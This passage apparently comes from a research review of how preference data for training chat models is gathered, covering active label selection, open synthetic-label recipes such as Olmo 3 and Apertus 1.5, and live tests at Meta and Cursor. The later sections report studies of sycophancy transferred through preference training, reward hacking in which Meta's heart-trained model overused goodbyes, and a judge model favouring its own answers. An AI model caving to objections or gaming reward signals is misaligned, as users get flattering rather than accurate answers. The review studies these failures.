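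The new result is harder to reconcile with *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), which also selected pairs by the variance among an ensemble of reward models but did not significantly beat random selection. Its pairs came from a fixed dataset of summaries, whereas the Google DeepMind method chooses from the 120 possible pairs among 16 new answers to each prompt. This wider choice may explain the difference, but no one has tested the Google DeepMind method on choices made by people.

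### Small sets of human labels

Other studies have used human labels, though not always new ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a whole dataset and trained a reward model on those labels. GPT-4o's label was likely to be wrong where the reward model's scores did not clearly support it, so the researchers used human labels for some of those pairs and repeated the process. On Anthropic's public preference data, with human labels for 6% of the pairs (about 9,700), the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o.

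They then used DPO to train a small model on each version of the labels. With GPT-4o's labels alone, the trained model beat the SFT model 49.2% of the time. Adding human labels for randomly chosen pairs raised this to 52.5%, and adding the same number for targeted pairs raised it to 58.1%. Human labels for every pair gave 55.7%. However, the "human" labels came from the existing dataset, and the researchers had reversed 25% of them to match another reward model. This removed many errors but probably also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict.

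*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a Google test with real experts on classifying unsafe ads. A language model labeled a large collection of ads, and experts then judged the borderline cases, which were similar ads with different labels. A 3.25-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 250 to 450 expert labels agreed with experts more than one fine-tuned on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert labels raised the score from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. A 1.8-billion-parameter model did not improve meaningfully on either task.

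This experiment changed both the selection and the quality of the labels, so it does not show how much each contributed. Agreement between the crowdsourced and expert labels was only 0.59 and 0.41. Krause and Chang found that labels needed agreement above about 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably, which ordinary chatbot users are unlikely to reach. Sorting ads into two categories is also much simpler than judging open-ended answers.

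Experts can make a small set of labels more useful by writing down their reasons. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,034 preference examples, each with a scoring guide that a model drafted and doctors corrected. They condensed these guides into 119 principles, which a model can use to write scoring guides for new medical questions. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, ahead of OpenAI's o3. The benchmark also uses guides written by doctors to grade answers, which probably favours this kind of training.

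*ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among annotators to estimate how strong each preference was, and matched ordinary reward-model training with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge each pair, so the reduction in labels would be smaller. The time an annotator took to decide was not a useful signal, so behaviour that a company can record won't necessarily help.

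Selection has also worked with real people for personalization. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), 960 online workers each made a few comparisons, and the improvements seen with simulated users also appeared with them. The researchers assigned the workers preferences to follow, which may have made their choices more consistent than those of real users.

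### Paying for choices or collecting them from users

If the tenfold saving holds with human annotators, a developer without users can afford enough comparisons. At the prices and pace that Liu and colleagues reported for Skywork-Reward-V2, 20,000 labels would cost $2,000 to $14,000 and take about seven to ten weeks. Online training would split the work into about 313 batches, and the annotators would have to finish each batch before the next began. Specialists would cost more, and the developer would still have to find suitable prompts.

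A company with a chatbot can use its users' reactions as labels, such as the hearts that Meta collects. If one message in 1,000 gets a reaction, a small product with 100,000 messages a day would need 200 days to collect 20,000 reactions (20 million messages) and about five and a half years to collect 200,000 (200 million messages). A very popular chatbot could collect either number quickly, so a method that needs fewer labels would save it much less time.

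But 20,000 reactions are not equivalent to 20,000 selected comparisons. A heart shows that a user liked one answer, but not which answer they liked it more than. Users also choose which answers to react to, and many hearts may go to answers that the reward model already scores highly. Google DeepMind needed fewer labels partly because it avoided uninformative ones like these.

Side-by-side choices, like those in ChatGPT, are much closer, because the company controls which two answers appear. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are well placed to judge answers to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully. They propose showing answers from a stronger and a weaker model and estimating each user's attentiveness, η, from this formula:

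P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η·(μ − 1/2)

μ is how often a fully attentive user picks the stronger model. If μ is 70%, a user with an η of 0.5 picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and one who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. The company then trains only on choices from attentive users.

Telling careless users from attentive ones takes a long history of their choices. In ten comparisons, someone clicking at random has a 17% chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times. Regular users of a commercial chatbot can supply a long enough history, unlike most people in WildChat. The filter may also discard people with unusual tastes, since a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers looks inattentive. Accounting for careless annotators still seems worthwhile. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text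 Annotations* (2026), methods that accounted for unreliable annotators did better than methods that selected examples only by how informative they were.

Unlike paid annotation, live selection makes the product worse for the people using it. DRTS pairs a good answer with a bad one, so a company that used it on live traffic would deliberately show its customers bad answers. Selecting uncertain pairs is less harmful, but it still interrupts people with a choice they did not ask for.

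A company that accepts this drawback could run online RLHF on its own traffic, using current requests and the choices of the users who made them. Frequent updates are practical, since Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already retrains a model rapidly on live use. Additional data could also become more valuable. The curves that Asghari and colleagues fitted imply that increasing the number of choices fiftyfold, from 20,000 to 1 million, would bring as much improvement online as a 5,000-fold increase would offline. If that is right, active selection makes it cheaper for a small developer to reach a given standard, but it also gives a company with millions of users more reason to keep collecting data.

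Selecting examples for labelling also works better with a larger pool. Fewer than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic were clickbait, but about 40% of the examples in its final expert-labelled sets were violations. With clickbait at under 1% of traffic, finding 180 clickbait ads would mean searching at least 18,000 ads. A company with a large private log can search it for rare chatbot requests in the same way, then pay experts to judge a few hundred of them.

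## Training recipes built on curated and synthetic preferences

A developer without users can train an assistant on public prompts and get the answers and labels from other models. Several groups have published such recipes in enough detail for others to check, and some of the resulting models compete with those of companies that run popular chatbots. But nearly all the recipes use answers or judgements from commercial models, whose makers may have trained them on private user data. The recipes are therefore clearer evidence of what one developer can do without its own user data than of what the field could do if no developer had any.

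### From LIMA to Tülu 3

An early result suggested that alignment might need very little data of any kind. For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any preference data. About three-quarters of the examples came from public sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Human judges rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

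Later developers kept the emphasis on quality but not the small scale. *Olmo 3* reports 2.15 million prompts for SFT alone for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning. More than half of these prompts teach mathematics, programming, logic or tool use, skills that 1,000 examples could hardly cover. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) lists 3.0 million SFT examples and a preference dataset that covers only 2,243 prompts.

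Preference labels became synthetic in stages. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model chose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles, while people still judged helpfulness. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Hugging Face used these ratings to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with DPO. Zephyr beat Llama 2 Chat 70B, which Meta had trained on human preferences, on MT-Bench. However, GPT-4 also judged the answers on MT-Bench, so the test favoured a model trained on GPT-4's ratings.

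Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, became the standard open recipe in late 2024. For its preference data, strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2025). The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one, and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. The scoring cost about $10,000, compared with $500,000 for what Lambert calls a smaller contract for human labels. DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0. The institute used the same practices for its next models, with more permissively licensed data (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

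### Two weak answers can teach a stronger model

Tülu 3 depended on models much stronger than the one being trained. Geng and colleagues removed those stronger models from the preference stage. They kept Tülu's prompts and SFT model, but took every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B, a small Alibaba model about as capable as the SFT model, and every rejected answer from the even smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They always counted the larger model's answer as better, without evaluating either one. Training on these pairs gave an average score of 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu data, and generating them took about 6% as much computation.

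According to the delta learning hypothesis, preference training can improve a model through the difference between two answers, even if the model could already write a better answer than either.

DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, as a toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in its answers. When they fine-tuned it to imitate answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs brought the average down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at about 6. The model had learned to add headings rather than to use three, and it went far past the number in the preferred answers. Training could exaggerate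 an unintended difference between paired answers in the same way.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Each model is then a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one:

accuracy = 1 − arccos(α)/π

In an invented example, a student has an α of 0.8 and is right about 80% of the time, while two teachers have an α of 0.6 and 0.3 and are right about 70% and 60% of the time. Imitating either teacher would tend to make the student worse. Training the student to prefer the first teacher's labels to the second's moves it along the difference between their directions, which has a component of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 towards the correct direction. The teachers' mistakes also push the student at right angles to the correct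 direction. In a space with many dimensions, these mistakes are usually mostly unrelated to the student's own, so they do limited harm if training stops in time.

Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap improved results only until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. They built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and measured the gap with GPT-4o's scores. The original Tülu data was already past that threshold, which helps explain why its much better answers brought no advantage. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse than it had been after SFT, perhaps because the training discouraged answers that were better than its own.

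GPT-4o's labels added surprisingly little. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs, and training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the rule that the larger model always wins. Its labels did raise the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 57.7 to 62.4.

This result is limited evidence about the value of user data. The 11 benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, and only AlpacaEval comes close to measuring what people like. A larger model is usually more capable than a smaller one from the same family, so the difference between their answers is useful for training. But model size is no guide to whether a grieving user wants advice or sympathy. The SFT model had also already learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers, so the weak pairs refined a model trained partly on stronger sources.

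### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 used delta learning in a full training recipe. The preference data for its Instruct model has about 260,000 pairs. In roughly half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. In about as many, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from those written by a pool of open models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations in which a model wrote the user's turns.

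*Olmo 3* reports that the developers first updated their earlier recipe with a newer judge and newer models to write the answers, but this did not help on average. The answers were all good, so there was little difference between them to learn from. Scores recovered once the developers always included answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

| Preference data for a 7B Olmo 3 model | Average of nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
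| --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer judge and answer models | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Large Qwen over small Qwen, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 | 49.8 |

The last row suggests that GPT-4.1's judgements contain information that the size rule does not. But about two-thirds of that final gain comes from one reasoning test, BigBench-Hard, so the case for combining the two is slightly weaker than the averages imply. The newer judge and models brought a large improvement on AlpacaEval even when the average did not change.

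The same comparison in the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, gives the strongest support for delta learning at scale. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate Qwen3-32B's answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it to prefer those same answers to Qwen3-0.6B's raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. Later reinforcement learning also ended with a higher average when it followed a preference stage (74.1) than when it didn't (71.9).

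*Olmo 3* reports that scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then stalled or fell, while scores on a mathematics test kept improving for longer. The developers therefore tuned the size of the dataset. A company with a hundred million ratings would also have to decide how many to use, at least with DPO on data prepared in advance.

Unlike its labels, many of Olmo's prompts came from real people. WildChat supplied 302,406 of the SFT prompts (14%) and 30,248 of the preference prompts (12%). In a test on an older model, the developers added up to 100,000 examples of one kind at a time to a basic SFT mix. Adding WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2, while none of the seven other additions raised it above 6.8. WildChat also gave the highest overall average, with small losses on a science test and on instruction following.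 The other additions covered areas such as mathematics, code and safety, so the test shows that a chat model needs chat data, but not that real users' chats work better than synthetic ones. The developers had also replaced many of WildChat's old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1, which may account for part of the gain.

The public log needed a lot of cleaning. For the reinforcement-learning stage, the developers limited each fictional character to ten prompts after finding 1,284 appearances of Natsuki and 1,243 of Monika, both from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, in an intermediate set of 57,819 prompts. They sorted prompts using a list of topics from a published study of private ChatGPT conversations, and removed or cut back image requests and empty greetings. They also cite that study as a reason for building a quick model for advice and information, so the study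 gave them some of what they could have learned from private logs.

Olmo's final 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 93.4 on a mathematics benchmark, against 84.3 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B without reasoning. On AlpacaEval it scored 59.8, against 67.9 for the same Qwen model and 84.3 for a newer one. The Olmo team trained the model to give shorter answers, and model judges tend to prefer long ones, which explains at least part of the AlpacaEval gap. Any remaining gap would be consistent with user data mattering most for ordinary conversation.

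### Apertus 1.5

The Swiss AI Initiative published a fuller open recipe in *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026). The recipe reuses Olmo 3's preference prompts but discards the answers and labels. Twenty-four open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, wrote new answers, and a large Qwen model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities as UltraFeedback. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a pair, a rule that Melikidze and colleagues had tested earlier. The developers released the pairs and all the scored answers.

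| Preference stage | Olmo 3 Instruct | Apertus 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 259,922, of which 12% from WildChat | 245,898 of the same prompts, of which 11% from WildChat |
| Answers | Two Qwen models for about half, a pool of open models for most of the rest | 24 open-weight models for the 70B version, then the model in training; only the model in training for the 8B version |
| Labels | Model size for about half, GPT-4.1 for most of the rest | Two Qwen models |

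For the 8-billion-parameter model, the developers used online DPO instead of the stored pairs. The current model wrote 12 answers to each prompt, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored them, and the best and worst answers formed a pair that was used immediately to update the model. The run took less than 12 hours on 24 computing nodes. A developer can therefore do online preference training without users, provided the scoring model's scores are good enough.

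In *Apertus 1.5*, online DPO improved scores more than DPO on stored pairs. Starting from the same SFT model, DPO on stored pairs left the IFEval score at about 80, while online DPO raised it to 86.1, matching a separate stage of reinforcement learning in which programs checked every instruction. The difference was smaller across all subjects. On an intermediate version of the model, the average on benchmarks not used during development rose from 49.3 to 50.8 with stored pairs and to 52.0 with online DPO.

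Online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle, so its developers trained it on the stored pairs first. Together the two steps raised its average from 55.3 to 61.2 and its AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4. Its answers also grew from 253 to 495 tokens, so some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect length.

The final stage of Apertus's training uses the self-distillation method that Kleine Buening and colleagues applied to WildChat follow-ups, but without real user replies. Instead, a judge reads the model's answer along with the Apertus charter, a statement of the values the model should follow, and writes a criticism. With real follow-ups, the method had added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval to an Olmo 3 model already trained with DPO. Apertus needed only 8,354 prompts, and adding more made no measurable difference. A criticism based on a charter is clearer than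 most users' replies and applies a standard the developer chose, but it can't reveal that the charter leaves out something people care about.

The preference stage affected safety differently across the recipes. It raised the two Apertus models' average safety scores by 3.9 and 5.4 points. In Olmo 3, it lowered the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score from 92.1 to 88.9 and left the 7-billion-parameter model's score about the same.

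### Bought labels and public writing

Some open recipes still use human labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA paid annotators to label more than 40,000 comparisons across general questions, science, code and several languages, and released them under a permissive licence. Reward models trained on this data reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Both scores were about ten points above the best previously reported for reward models. These are good results for a dataset smaller than UltraFeedback, though Skywork-Reward-V2 soon did better by using models to extend a smaller set of human-checked labels.

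In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues collected human and model labels for the same set of about 10,000 comparisons and trained a system to decide which comparisons to send to people. Reward models trained on the resulting mixtures scored 7 to 13 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only model labels. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. It seems wasteful for a developer with a limited labelling budget to buy human labels for comparisons that any competent model gets right.

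Preference data can also come from what people have already written in public. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that someone who posts a review or an explanation is often answering a question other people have. A model infers that question from the post. If the post says a cast-iron pan is the best way to cook a steak, the question might be whether to use a grill, a pan or an oven. The model in training then writes several answers, and a small reward model scores them using the original post as a reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair.

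The researchers, at Amazon and the University of Notre Dame, compared 60,000 such posts with 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using the same reward model for both. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 17.1 on AlpacaEval before DPO, 35.9 after DPO with the public posts, and 26.6 after DPO with UltraFeedback. With a less thoroughly trained starting model, the gap between the two datasets was only 2 points. The datasets differed in their prompts as well as their reference texts, and the "user-generated" collection included encyclopedia material, code and an existing instruction dataset, so the larger gain is hard to attribute to anyone's preferences.

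A smaller test is more convincing. Tan and colleagues trained one model on Goodreads book reviews and another on questions from the same reviews. For the second model, they hid the reviews from the reward model when it scored the answers. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the first model's answers in 27.1% of comparisons and the second's in 17.4%, with ties in the rest. Access to readers' opinions evidently helped modestly, and no chatbot company owns that feedback. However, reviews cover books and household products far better than the private writing and unfinished work that people bring to a chatbot.

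### How independent these recipes are

All of the current recipes use user data, though not private user data, since WildChat's users agreed to publication. WildChat was the largest single source of ordinary chat prompts for Olmo 3 and Apertus. UltraFeedback also took some of its prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. A few hundred thousand public prompts seem to have been enough for the Olmo 3 and Apertus teams, though neither could test whether a million private ones would have been better.

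The recipes depend more deeply on other models for answers and preference judgements. GPT-4.1 labelled about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs and rewrote many of its SFT answers. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the chat answers for Olmo 3's reasoning version. Apertus avoids closed models at the preference stage, but Qwen models supplied 76% of the preferred answers in its stored pairs, and a Qwen model scored the answers. That judge was also one of the 24 models whose answers were compared. It ranked its own answers first for 21.6% of prompts, more often than those of a newer Qwen model, even though the newer model had a higher average score. *Apertus 1.5* acknowledges that the judge may have favoured its own answers.

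These companies have not published enough for outsiders to tell how much of the judges' preferences came from users, contractors, other models or written rules. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on its customers' prompts and on contractors' rankings. Alibaba used in-house preference data to train the reward model for QwQ-32B, and QwQ-32B generated reasoning and solutions for Olmo 3. It is quite possible that ratings from users of commercial chatbots shaped GPT-4.1 or Qwen, and that open models now inherit some of the benefit.

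*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hidden trait can easily be transferred this way. The researchers asked Olmo 3 models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, then had a simulated user object, in 11 different wordings. The 7-billion-parameter model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after the preference stage. Later training did not undo the change.

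The training data contained almost nothing that could have directly taught the student to give in to objections. Only 11 of the 260,000 pairs had a user correcting a fact, and in those the user had reason to. The fault came from the models that wrote the answers, as in the bold-headings experiment. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and training that prefers the larger model's answers makes the student more like that model and less like the smaller one in every respect, including this one. When Blank and colleagues reversed the pairs, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the student gave in only 0.6% of the time. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

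Having a model judge the pairs helped somewhat. Training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half the increase in the fault, probably because the preferred answers came from many models rather than one that gives in easily. The original Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o, slightly reduced the fault.

The study shows that a student model can pick up a teacher's habits from answers that look harmless, but it leaves open whether Qwen's habit of giving in came from its users. Larger models in several families tend to give in more often, and annotators who like agreement could equally have caused the habit.

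Because Olmo 3 depends on judge models, its success does not prove that nobody needs private user data. Private data may have mattered a great deal in the first place, with its benefits now spreading through the models that companies sell or release. Or it may have mattered little, and the judges may have learned their preferences mainly from paid annotators and written rules. A single developer can be fairly indifferent between these possibilities as long as good judges remain available, although some companies object to others training on their outputs. The difference matters a lot for the field as a whole, because in the first case somebody has to keep collecting the data.

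Two findings weakly support the second possibility. In delta learning, the size rule worked as well as GPT-4o's judgement on most benchmarks, so the judge's preferences added little. The Apertus model also followed the charter better when it criticized its own answers than when Qwen criticized them, with win rates of 73.2% and 67.4%. The developers still chose Qwen because self-criticism lowered mathematics performance by about 3%. However, the Apertus model had already learned from a Qwen judge by then, and the small models in the delta learning experiments were also commercial. A clean test would use answers and judges that trace back entirely to documented data, and nobody has run one at this scale.

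### Where synthetic labels do worst

Model judges are least reliable on matters of taste. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed at a similar rate, 63%, so much of the shortfall comes from people disagreeing with one another. A single synthetic label doesn't preserve these disagreements. Knowing a user's history can recover some of the differences between people, as Jin and colleagues found with personas.

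Judges also tend to score separate qualities similarly. Across 6.2 million answers, the Apertus judge's scores for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. The developers reasonably concluded that they could use helpfulness alone for online training. But a helpful answer and an honest one sometimes differ, for example when the honest answer is that nobody knows, and a judge whose scores barely distinguish the two is unreliable in those cases.

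Length is the clearest example of judges' ratings differing from people's preferences. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered preference pairs, the preferred answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. The developers capped the difference at 100 tokens for chat. Benchmark scores dropped at first, particularly in mathematics, but staff who tried the models almost always preferred the shorter answers. The developers had to settle the question with these informal trials, which *Olmo 3* calls "vibe tests", whereas a company with a live product could have asked thousands of customers.

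Evidence about groups under-represented in the training data is older and less direct. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans from 60 demographic groups. The models' views differed from the average respondent's as much as Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change differ from each other, and people over 65 were among the groups whose views the models reflected worst. The study tested opinions rather than preference labels, but the same models could also have been used as judges. Data from a company's own users might not correct this problem, since the same groups may be under-represented among them.

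LLM judges are also inconsistent across languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models judge equivalent material in 25 languages. Consistency across languages averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and it was worst in languages with little training data. Recipes do little about this at the preference stage. In *Apertus 1.5*, the main multilingual source supplies 2.4% of the preference pairs, though multilingual and regional data make up about 41% of the text examples for SFT.

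Long conversations are scarce in these datasets. Only about 30,000 of Apertus's 3.7 million text examples for SFT have three or more turns, and about 4% of Olmo 3's preference pairs have more than one turn. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations that averaged four to five user messages each, but they had excluded conversations without a follow-up.

Developers can generate longer conversations, as the Apertus team did. One model planned a dialogue with a hidden trap, such as an early instruction that matters again several turns later, and then also played the assistant. A second model checked the results, and the team kept only the dialogues in which the assistant remembered the earlier context. The resulting 30,000 dialogues improved performance on vaguer instructions, but they cover only the traps that the planning model can generate. The sycophancy that Blank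 and colleagues measured appears on the second turn, when a user objects to a correct answer, and neither the GPT-4.1 judge nor the Olmo 3 preference data targeted it.

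## Live tests in deployed products

Open recipes show how far a developer can get without its own user data, but they don't measure what that data would have added. A few companies have published tests that come closer to measuring this. They trained a model on their users' reactions and then measured how users responded to the new version, in most cases with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a product. Meta used hearts on chatbot messages, while Cursor, Tencent and Microsoft used programmers' responses to suggested code. The companies reported all of these results themselves, and none of them compared the new version with one trained on purchased labels that cost the same.

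### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a message to leave a heart, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on hearts partly because they were the best predictor of whether new users stayed. When a user's rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up. But people who already enjoy a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so this does not show that a model that gets more hearts keeps more users.

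The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, to estimate the chance that an answer would get a heart. If 0.1% of messages get a heart, a product needs about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts. On later conversations, the model scored an answer with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time.

Han and colleagues measured what a developer loses by using ratings of single answers instead of preference pairs. They took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. However, the labels came from annotators who had seen both answers, while a user who leaves a heart has usually seen only one.

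The classifier predicted users' reactions to new models very well. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the classifier's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users. Meta can therefore screen out a version that would earn fewer hearts before any user sees it. But Meta had not trained any of the ten directly to earn hearts, and a score can become less reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

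Han and colleagues then used the hearts classifier as a reward in training three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, giving it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions also used a reward model for helpfulness, trained on annotators' comparisons, with a weight of 0.7, and one for safety, with a weight of 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

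| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrongful refusals | Answers containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is a rise from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 19%. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one person can send many. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

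The paper describes the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages don't mean much because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula directly, a difference of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer an answer from the version without hearts about 56% of the time, which is a real loss but a smaller one than 16% suggests.

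The training also produced reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and, when a user typed gibberish, said goodbye several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The extra goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% gain. If saying "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart, they would have raised the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a warmer, more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues identify as the main change. Answer length hardly changed.

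### Why more hearts can mean a worse answer

Even in the most successful version, almost 99.9% of messages got no heart, and the test does not show whether those answers became better or worse. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, which matters when someone asks about a drug dose. Han and colleagues concluded that the classifier was likely to be useful only for tone or style.

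Users also don't always need warmth. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that the day is going badly. The original model offers to listen and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply that the classifier scored higher ends instead with reassurance and a list of resources. Some people would prefer the second reply, but a classifier that favours endings is a poor way to decide when to end a conversation with an unhappy user.

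Training on the hearts also raised safety violations by more than a percentage point in both versions, even though the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to limit them. As with WildReward, the classifier sometimes gave low scores to answers that rightly refused, and filtering the training data helped only marginally. The paper reports no test for sycophancy, the fault that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update.

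Hearts gave Meta some information about what its users enjoy. But since training on them mainly affected tone, annotators told to prefer warm answers might have produced much of the same gain. Meta could have checked this by training another version on the choices of annotators asked to pick the answer they would be more likely to give a heart.

### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Programmers respond to code suggestions far more often than chatbot users leave heart reactions. Tab, a model in the Cursor code editor, predicts the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. If the editor shows the prediction, the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it or keep typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025.

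Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, then showing it has an expected reward of:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

When p is 0.4, the expected reward is 0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. When p is 0.2, the expected reward is −0.05, so the model should show nothing. The threshold is 25%, where one accepted suggestion exactly offsets three rejected ones. Cursor had to choose that trade-off itself because it could not have derived it from its records of clicks. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would have lowered the threshold to 10%. The actual reward also depends on the length of a suggestion and on jumps to other parts of the code.

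The training uses a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. It changes the model's parameters in the direction given by the average of:

R · ∇log π(a | s)

In this formula, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the suggestion, π is the probability the model gives that suggestion, and R is the reward. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that would make the suggestion more likely, which a negative reward reverses.

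This estimate is correct only for on-policy data, and Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect reactions to it. At 400 million requests a day, each round takes in roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Simulations by Asghari and colleagues suggest that a developer can get the benefits of fresh answers with far fewer judgements, but paid annotators could not supply reactions from programmers in the middle of their own work.

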